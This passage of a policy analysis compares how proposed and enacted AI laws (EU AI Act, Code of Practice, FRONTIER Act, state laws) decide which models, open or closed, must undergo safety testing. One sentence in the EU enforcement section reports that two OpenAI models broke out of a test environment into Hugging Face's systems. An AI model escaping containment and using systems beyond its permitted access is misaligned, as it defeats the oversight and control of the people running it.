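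Training cost is a narrower measure because it concerns one model. Developers can also easily understate it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but this excluded the cost of training an R1-series model whose outputs it had used to improve V3. Developers can also leave out the cost of abandoned versions and data preparation.

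Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a model's technical development, except work that only reduces risk to society. They would also exclude free resources that somebody else released openly, partly because their cost is often impossible to trace. This creates a loophole for open-weight developers, who could publish a half-trained model, download it again and count it as free. Casper and colleagues suggest closing it by counting anything the developer released shortly before the project began, for example within the previous six months.

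They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rule. Text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while text generated by a model is cheap but takes a lot, so a developer facing only one threshold could stay below it by switching to the other kind of data. If a rule applied only to models that exceed both thresholds, a developer could avoid it by staying below either one.

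### Number of users

The AI Act presumes that a model has a large market impact once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting as a user anyone who sends a model more than a set number of requests in a period such as a month. Each company that hosts the model would report its figure, and the regulator would add them up.

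This method works for open-weight models that other companies host, even when the developer doesn't know how many people use them, but it leaves out people who run a model on their own machines. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts as a substitute because downloads don't show how many people use a model in a given month or whether they live in the EU. The method can also miss users of a closed model. A business customer may build the model into an app with thousands of users, who are counted only if the app's operator reports them. Because each model is counted separately, a developer could also keep each count low by dividing its customers among several near-identical versions.

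Even an accurate count of users would be a poor trigger for the tests discussed here. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with political, social and cultural biases, which do more harm as more people use a model, and they don't think a large number of users alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A model with a few hundred users could still help one of them plan an attack. User numbers make more sense as a reason to add duties after release.

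### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a developer's research budget to decide who is covered, and then regulate the company's activities as a whole. They argue that some of the most serious risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method that lets a rival build a dangerous model, or fail to screen an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might combine a highly capable agent that knows little biology with a weaker model that knows a lot about it. Hundreds of small models working together could be dangerous even if each one fell below a compute threshold.

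Regulating companies also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to new tools, and a rule that applies to each new model has to specify which of these changes create one. A company-wide rule can require regular reports on whatever the company is training or using, with an extra report before a major change. US law regulates many banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly and the risk depends on how the whole firm behaves.

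The main objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers with modest budgets. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would then be inadequate on its own, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They suggest that this would justify heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. California's legislature anticipated the same problem in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

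Open weights make the objection stronger, because inspecting a company reveals nothing about what other people do with a model it has already published.

However, a law can regulate whole companies without using company size as the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves describe a hybrid in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP brings a developer's other activities into scope. They think this would keep some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds but could be a sensible intermediate step. A capability trigger could work the same way, so a lawmaker who accepts the case for supervising companies doesn't have to exempt small ones.

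### Three proposals from 2026

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) combines a compute threshold with a company filter. A developer is covered if:

training compute > 10^25 FLOP **and** (annual AI revenue > $500 million **or** annual AI research spending > $1 billion)

The rule would cover a developer only if it met the compute condition and at least one of the two financial conditions. If any one of the three were enough, the rule would cover a bank that spent heavily on AI research without training a large model. If all three were necessary, it would exempt a laboratory that spent $5 billion a year but had little revenue. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation and have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. It also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train.

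The financial conditions could exempt many developers that pass the compute threshold. If a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $50 million, a company could pay for 20 such runs before its spending reached $1 billion, although salaries and experiments would use up part of that amount.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposes combining compute and spending thresholds, with no revenue test. The rules would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

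OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) sets no numerical thresholds. OpenAI would require CAISI to evaluate "the most capable frontier models" before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. Developers above "specified capability thresholds" would undergo periodic assessments by independent organisations, and "large frontier developers" would pay for an annual audit. A legislator would have to define each of these three scopes.

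In a line-by-line commentary, Khan (2026) points out that OpenAI's promise to protect start-ups depends on who pays for compliance and where the threshold, which is still undefined, is set. Without those details, the tests could become a costly barrier for any start-up about to reach the frontier. Khan also identifies a gap for open-weight models, since the duty to report safety incidents relies on developers seeing how people use their models, which they can't do once the weights are public.

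OpenAI's head of global affairs later wrote that the rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and should not become "open-weights policy by another name" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This combines two criteria, resources and capability, and a small company with a frontier model meets the second but perhaps not the first.

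### Four invented developers

The following developers are fictional, but they show how these rules would work in practice.

| | Closed laboratory | Open-weight laboratory | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Public | Public | Public |
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Distance behind the best model | None | 4 months | 7 months | Over 2 years |
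| Annual AI revenue | $20 billion | $200 million | $5 million | None |
| Annual AI research spending | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $600 million | $20 million |
| Part spent on training | $5 billion | $500 million | $300 million | $1 million |

The start-up has raised plenty of money from investors and gives its model away to attract attention. Applying five possible rules to the four developers gives these results:

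| Rule | Closed laboratory | Open-weight laboratory | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue above $500 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| ARI's proposal | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| No more than a year behind, open or closed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

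OpenAI's blueprint is missing because nobody could fill in its row without knowing the thresholds.

A revenue test alone exempts the open-weight laboratory, even though its model is only four months behind the best in the world. If the laboratory kept the same weights private and sold access for $600 million a year, it would be covered. The model's abilities would be the same, and the developer would have more control over how people used them. The laboratory is out of scope because it publishes its weights, even though the rule never mentions open weights.

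Anthropic's spending condition brings the laboratory back under its rule, but not the start-up, which is below both financial thresholds. ARI's rule does cover the start-up, even though its compute threshold is ten times higher than Anthropic's, because its spending threshold is much lower and it has no revenue threshold. But if the start-up had trained the same model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, ARI's rule would exempt it too, and only the one-year limit would still apply.

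Exempting the start-up would save money and staff time that it could use to compete with much larger companies, and a regulator may prefer to concentrate on a few developers. But the start-up's model is seven months behind the frontier and can't be recalled, so a mistake would be hard to correct. Lawmakers could keep the test and reduce the burden by having the government carry out the testing at public expense. ARI already wants government examiners to do the first round of testing for every covered developer, and lawmakers could extend that to companies too small to meet the financial thresholds.

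## The European Union's conditional exemption

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are the main guide to who has to comply. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

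A developer has to answer up to three questions:

1. Is the model general-purpose? If not, the duties below don't apply.
2. Does it present systemic risk? If so, all the duties apply, whatever the licence.
3. If it doesn't, has the developer released it under a free and open-source licence? If so, some of the paperwork falls away.

The Act covers developers anywhere in the world who make a model available in the EU, even if it is free or offered as a download. It applies only to commercial activity, so a hobbyist's upload may fall outside it.

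### Duties at each outcome

The exemption is in *Article 53*, part of the European Commission's official online edition of the law. *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, compares most of the duties in this table.

| Duty | Ordinary model, no qualifying licence | Ordinary model, open-source | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
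| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
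| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption never excuses a developer from safety testing, because ordinary models have no testing duty, open or closed, and models that do have one don't qualify for the exemption. It does excuse developers of ordinary open-source models from the technical documentation required for closed ones, which has to describe how the developer tested the model and what it found.

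For testing, the Act works like the capability exemption in the earlier comparison of four models. It would require safety tests for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 if they count as systemic-risk models, but not for gpt-oss-20b or its imaginary closed twin.

The Commission excuses open-source developers from the documentation duties because open models contribute to research and economic growth, and because publishing the weights, the architecture and information on usage already provides much of the transparency that the documents are for. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, since the weights reveal little about that data or whether the developer respected copyright. Slaughter and May explain that the exemption ends for the most powerful models because being open-source is not enough to reduce their risks.

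### Which models are general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A developer can't easily check that, so the Commission added a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because that is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

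The definition overrides the rule of thumb when the two conflict. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather isn't general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. A model below 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The definition can also exclude a specialised biology model, even a dangerous one.

### Which models present systemic risk

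A model presents systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a figure the Commission can amend. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as presenting systemic risk.

Developers have to estimate their compute before a large training run starts. If they expect to cross the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Besides the formula based on parameters and tokens, they can use one based on hardware:

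training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or about 23 days on 10,000 chips.

The guidelines settle some questions about which compute counts toward the thresholds. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private synthetic training data and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The same rule would seem to cover failed attempts in reinforcement learning. Compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, or training the older model in distillation doesn't count. Neither does compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so on a literal reading, a developer near the threshold could lower its total by publishing its synthetic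 data.

The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

### Rebutting the presumption

A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP of training compute can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model doesn't present systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, along with details such as the model's size, architecture and data.

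The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so the standard rises with the frontier. For example, if a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP while the leaders use 5 × 10^26, the model is barely above the compute threshold. If its scores are also far behind, the developer has a reasonable case for an exemption. The Commission can therefore exempt some of the growing number of models that cross a fixed threshold without being near the frontier.

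Developers can't use safeguards to rebut a model's systemic-risk classification. A closed developer, for example, can use content filters to meet the systemic-risk duties but not to avoid them. This keeps the scope rule neutral between open and closed models, because otherwise only closed developers could rely on controls that operate on their own servers.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the developer has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.

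### Models below the threshold

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designating a model below 10^25 FLOP:

- number of parameters
- quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- types of input and output, such as text and images
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach, particularly among registered business users in the EU
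- number of registered end users

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The model's developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. For open-weight models, the two criteria based on registered users are weak, since people who download a model don't have to register with its developer.

Timing is a bigger problem, because duties under a designation begin when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. If the Commission learns of an efficient open-weight model only when it is released, the developer's duty to test starts after the weights are public.

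In principle the Act already covers such a model without a designation, because any model that matches the most advanced ones presents systemic risk, regardless of its training compute. But for a newly trained model, only the compute threshold currently triggers the duty to notify. A developer with an efficient frontier model would have to recognise for itself that the duties applied, and the Commission might not know to check. The result could be the same "null compliance" as under New York's AI rule.

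### What counts as free and open-source

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to meet conditions on the licence, publication and payment.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It can also include proportionate terms restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The developer can check users' identities for security reasons, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

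The developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a product. The Act doesn't require the developer to publish the training data or code, so its standard is looser than strict definitions of open source, and many open-weight models can qualify if their licences do.

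The developer also can't charge for access, directly or indirectly. A model fails this condition if people can use it only on the developer's own site and have to pay or see advertisements there. It also fails if users have to hand over personal data for anything other than security. A developer can still publish its weights and sell optional extras, such as technical support or a premium version with more tools.

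Here is how three typical licences fare, assuming that the developer publishes everything required:

| Licence | Terms | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Anyone may use, change and share the model if they credit the developer | Yes |
| User cap | The same, but companies with over 100 million monthly users need a separate licence | No |
| Non-commercial | Anyone may use and change the model for research, but not for business | No |

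The user cap disqualifies a model from the exemption, even though the cap affects only a few very large companies. The Commission lists both user thresholds and research-only terms as disqualifying.

Suppose a company outside the EU trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it under one of the three licences. Under the permissive licence, it needs only the copyright policy and the data summary, though it also has a general duty to cooperate with regulators. Under the other two, it also has to prepare both sets of documentation and appoint an EU representative. If it had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP instead, the licence would make no difference, and the company would have to carry out the safety tests unless it rebutted the presumption.

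All three models are equally easy to download and misuse, so the licence should not determine who has to test. The Act uses the licence only to decide paperwork requirements. A drafter who copied the EU's definition of open source into an exemption from testing would make testing depend on the licence.

### Open weights under the Code of Practice

The Act states the systemic-risk duties in general terms. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a safety and security chapter, drafted by independent experts, that developers can follow to show that they comply. The Code is voluntary, and developers can choose another adequate method.

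Before release, a signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. It runs its own evaluations, normally has qualified outsiders run more, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It then describes all of this in a report to the AI Office. According to the Code, twenty business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

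These steps are the same for open and closed models, but open weights change what is needed to pass them. Evaluators have to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, who for an open-weight model include people able to fine-tune it. Safeguards have to be robust enough for the way the developer plans to release the model. One of the Code's suggestions is to offer hosted access first and hold back the weights.

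Signatories have to monitor how people use the model after release. An open-weight developer can't see what happens on other people's machines, but the Code also accepts indirect methods, such as user feedback and searches of public forums, software repositories and known malware. Özcan and colleagues note that, because monitoring is difficult, the Code encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

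The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. It also doesn't apply to any model that is less capable than one already available for download, since a thief could get a better model for free. As open-weight models improve, this second exemption will release more developers of closed models from the duty.

The reporting deadline suits closed models better than open-weight ones. Signatories must send the AI Office their report by the time they release a model. If the Office considers them to be acting in good faith, they can send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. They don't need the Office's approval to release the model. If the Office finds a serious flaw in the report on a hosted model, the developer can still restrict access, but thousands of people may already have downloaded an open-weight model by then.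 A drafter could fix this by requiring the full report a few weeks before any release of weights.

### A lighter path for similar models

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reference model must have either completed the full assessment with an acceptable result or reached the EU market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The signatory must also know the reference model well, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

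The signatory then compares the two models separately for each risk. The new model qualifies if:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm
- it scores no higher on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk
- no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk

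A qualifying model doesn't need outside evaluations for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the regular six-monthly update of its report. The developer still has to do its own assessment and report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

This path would help an open-weight developer that has already assessed one release and wants to publish a smaller or cheaper version. It is less useful for a developer that wants to compare its model with a rival's closed one, because the developer would need access to the rival's weights and enough other information to carry out a full assessment. A company could use its own closed model as the reference, but it would have to explain why publishing the weights, which would let others remove safeguards, doesn't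 materially increase the risk.

Under this path, a model with a small, permitted gain in capability can apparently become the reference for the next model after its own assessment. The gains could add up over several releases without any outside evaluation. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with judging marginal risk one release at a time.

### Signatories and enforcement

Özcan and colleagues noted reports in July 2025 that Mistral, the leading French open-weight developer, had committed to the Code. It was unclear at the time how open-weight developers elsewhere would respond. Developers that don't sign must show how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may reduce a signatory's fine because of steps the signatory has taken under the Code. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reported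 for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that more than 180 signatories, including OpenAI, had joined a different code on labelling AI-generated content.

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025, including open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

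Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Office asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their safety duties. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

Enforcement began soon after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*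 (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

The threat of a recall is much weaker for open-weight models because copies remain in circulation. Enforcement for these models depends mostly on what the Office can check before release. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

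The digital omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not change the open-source exemption. The official edition of the Act labels passages that the omnibus changed, and Article 53 has none. According to 高, the omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. Those rules concern systems and uses, so they don't affect which models need safety testing.

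### Objections from both sides

Open-source developers may find it hard to know whether they qualify, because a single clause can disqualify a licence and the guidelines explaining the conditions aren't binding. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community article published on Hugging Face two days after the duties began, was written to help developers work out whether the duties applied to them. The Commission's list of acceptable and unacceptable terms resolves many of these doubts, and developers who use a standard permissive licence have little to worry about. Those who write their own licences can be less certain, but a mistake would usually mean preparing documents rather than delaying a release for safety tests.

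The systemic-risk duties are a more serious concern for them. A developer that publishes weights can't promise that safeguards will survive fine-tuning. If only safeguards contain a dangerous ability in its model, the developer may be unable to show that the risks are acceptable. The Code would then prevent the release of the weights while allowing a closed model with the same ability. Supporters of the Code can reply that the risks differ because only the closed developer can block misuse. That reply is convincing for abilities that could cause mass casualties, but for lesser risks its strength depends on how much the release adds to what people can already download.

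Özcan and colleagues warn, on safety grounds, against a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and similarly capable open-weight models get very little. The Act treats both alike above the systemic-risk line, so the concern is capable models that fall below the compute threshold. They cite Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4, which the company flagged in 2025 as a possible weapons risk. An updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outperformed it on combined capability benchmarks, although those benchmarks don't measure that risk.

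Opus 4 was probably far above the EU's compute threshold. R1 was probably below it, like V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on. If R1 was below the threshold, DeepSeek had no duty to notify the Commission. The Commission could have designated R1, but anyone could already download it.

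## Laws and bills that cover models by size, open or closed

The EU excuses some open-source developers from paperwork. US state legislators and the sponsors of the most detailed federal bill instead set high size thresholds and impose the same duties on the developers of every model above them, whether or not anyone can download it. Some of those duties are much harder for open-weight developers to perform, a problem that came up early in California.

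### SB 1047 and its shutdown duty

California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, combined a compute threshold with a $100 million training-cost threshold. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover the largest and most powerful AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). An early version would have let developers claim a "limited duty exemption" if they had ruled out hazardous capabilities. Other developers of covered models would have had to keep safeguards in place and take precautions when releasing their models more widely.

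The bill also required developers to be able to shut down a covered model. Open-weight developers said they could not comply because they cannot switch off copies on other people's machines.

The strength of that objection depends on which copies a shutdown duty covers. If it covers every copy, nobody can lawfully publish the weights of a covered model. If it covers only the copies a developer controls, an open-weight developer can comply easily, but a shutdown leaves downloaded copies running.

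Some opponents claimed that SB 1047 would ban open-source AI altogether. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* began sceptical of the bill but, after going through an analysis by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that people had misrepresented it and that it was "a pretty good bill". The cost threshold would have excluded students and hobbyists, who don't spend $100 million on a training run. A large company that wanted to publish a frontier model would still have had grounds to object, because its model would have exceeded the threshold and faced the shutdown duty.

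The Nation (2024) published a defence of SB 1047 that described "an extraordinary lobbying effort" against the bill. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* collected the objections that spread after a disputed report that legislators had fast-tracked it.

### State laws that followed, and South Korea's

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which became the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its scope depends on training compute and company revenue, and it does not exempt open-weight models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states kept passing AI laws even as the Trump administration set out to remove regulation it considered burdensome.

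People tend to call three different requirements "safety testing". A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish what it does about serious risks. An audit duty requires it to pay an outsider to check whether it did what it published. A testing duty requires someone to examine the model itself for dangerous abilities. A developer can satisfy the first two with weak tests if it describes them honestly and carries them out.

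California's law and New York's amended law are disclosure laws. Illinois's bill adds third-party audits, which IAPP's *A View from DC* says distinguish it from the others. None of the three requires a model to pass a government test before release. The penalties are modest for companies of this size, with caps in the state laws of $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP.

South Korea's AI Basic Act also applies to models above a high size threshold, whether open or closed. Its implementing decree sets the threshold, which is a practical advantage because a government can usually amend a decree faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

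### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They published it in June 2026, days after an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the announcement of Claude Mythos's cyber capabilities persuaded Trahan to support a bill.

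The draft was 269 pages long, and much of it covered the workforce, research and cybersecurity (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as "still a visibility bill at heart", but one with strong enforcement powers.

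The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It expressly counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which removes an ambiguity in older compute thresholds. It then sorts developers into three tiers by their finances over the previous three years, including those of affiliates. The last column shows which tier each invented developer from the earlier comparison falls into.

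| Tier | Financial test | Main duties | Invented developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents | Start-up |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million **and** AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the government | Open-weight laboratory |
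| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion **and** AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Also have a licensed verification organisation assess its safety work at least every six months | Closed laboratory |

The invented university is far below the compute threshold and owes nothing.

The June draft set a single revenue threshold for its framework duty, $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The hypothetical open-weight laboratory, with AI revenue of $200 million a year, would have been exempt from that duty unless it had enough other income. The FRONTIER Act covers the laboratory because its revenue threshold is lower.

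The start-up still escapes because a developer must meet both financial conditions to leave the lowest tier. It earns $5 million a year, or $15 million over three years, so it could spend $20 billion on AI development and remain in that tier. A developer that gives its weights away and has no other business is most likely to be in that position. The bill counts all of a company's revenue, including advertising revenue, so a company like Meta does not escape this way.

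Only the upper tiers have anything close to a testing duty. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer sets risk thresholds, assesses each model against them and uses a third party in doing so. The developer chooses the thresholds and tests, but it must follow its framework, so skipping a promised test would break the law. A very large developer must also satisfy a verification organisation that its safety measures are adequate, judged by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

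In the lowest tier, a developer's report on a new model must include the results of any risk assessments done under its framework. But the developer doesn't need a framework, so it may have no results to report. The start-up could publish the weights of a model seven months behind the frontier with a page listing the model's languages, its intended uses and contact details.

### How the bill handles open weights

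The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which clearly includes publishing the weights. Releasing a model's weights also counts as a substantial modification where it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that has offered a model through a hosted service for six months would therefore have to publish a new report when it released the weights. This is a sensible way to draft an equal-treatment rule, because it applies the same duty to everyone while accounting for the change in risk when weights are released.

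The bill also doesn't impose the pointless duty of protecting weights that are already public. A framework has to describe how the developer protects "nonpublic model weights", so a developer that intends to publish a model needs to protect its weights only until release.

The definition of catastrophic risk is less clear. It covers a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Assistance with weapons counts only if it "is not publicly available". A separate clause excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it in "a source other than a foundation model".

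If an open-weight model already gives useful help with a biological weapon, a developer who wants to publish a second model that gives the same help could argue that the assistance is publicly available because anyone can download the first. The other clause suggests that Congress would not want other AI models to count toward the baseline. That reading would avoid the problem with marginal risk described earlier, in which each dangerous release excuses the next one. A drafter who prefers that reading should put the same limit in both clauses.

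### A threshold that can only go up

The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the official must consider whether "an increase is warranted", taking account of gains in algorithms and hardware, among other things.

Those gains are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover dangerous abilities. The bill requires the official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, but it does not let the official lower them, even if dangerous abilities appear in models below the threshold. It also has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a particular model below the threshold.

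Epoch AI put only two models above the threshold in mid-2025, and both were closed at the time. The rule would therefore have covered no known open-weight model, not even Llama 3.1 405B, even though it treats open and closed models identically.

The bill also restricts state law, which might have filled this gap. States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of how they manage those risks, or report incidents. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, counts the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override. The FRONTIER Act's restriction on states is narrower than the June draft's, which would have ended after three years, but it has no end date.

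The restriction protects anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, a far larger group than the developers with federal duties. The developer of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would have no duties under the federal act, and no state could make it publish a safety report or hire an auditor. A state could arguably still order the developer to run its own tests, as long as the state didn't require it to disclose the results. A drafter can avoid this gap by limiting the restriction to developers with federal duties.

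### Stopping a release

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This applies to developers in all three tiers. The process has two stages:

1. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary normally has to give notice first, along with a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order normally lasts no more than 45 days.
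2. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding of imminent risk. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but suing doesn't suspend it automatically.

Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can bring up to ten years in prison.

The power works at any time for a closed model, but works well for an open-weight model only before release. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A hosting site that kept distributing the weights in cooperation with the developer could also be bound. The order extends to modified versions of the model, but it apparently would not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

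The Secretary therefore needs to know about a dangerous open-weight model before its release, and the bill doesn't ensure that. A developer can publish its report on a new model at the same time as the model. Registration gives the government the names of a large developer's owners and contacts, but no details of its next model. The verification organisations could give an earlier warning, since they must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it, but they examine only very large developers. Neither of the two invented developers that publish frontier weights would have a verification organisation.

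A verification organisation that examines an open-weight developer may be stricter than it would be with a closed one. It can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A fix made after an open release won't reach existing copies, so a cautious verifier has good reason to insist on more evidence before release, though the bill doesn't require it to.

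### The Senate, Anthropic and SAFE AI proposals

Three other federal proposals appeared between September and December 2026.

| Proposal | Models in scope | Who checks them | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Still in dispute in September | The government could block a release, and the company could go to court |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models, following its June framework | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it |
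| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | An outside reviewer | Emergency authority over dangerous models |

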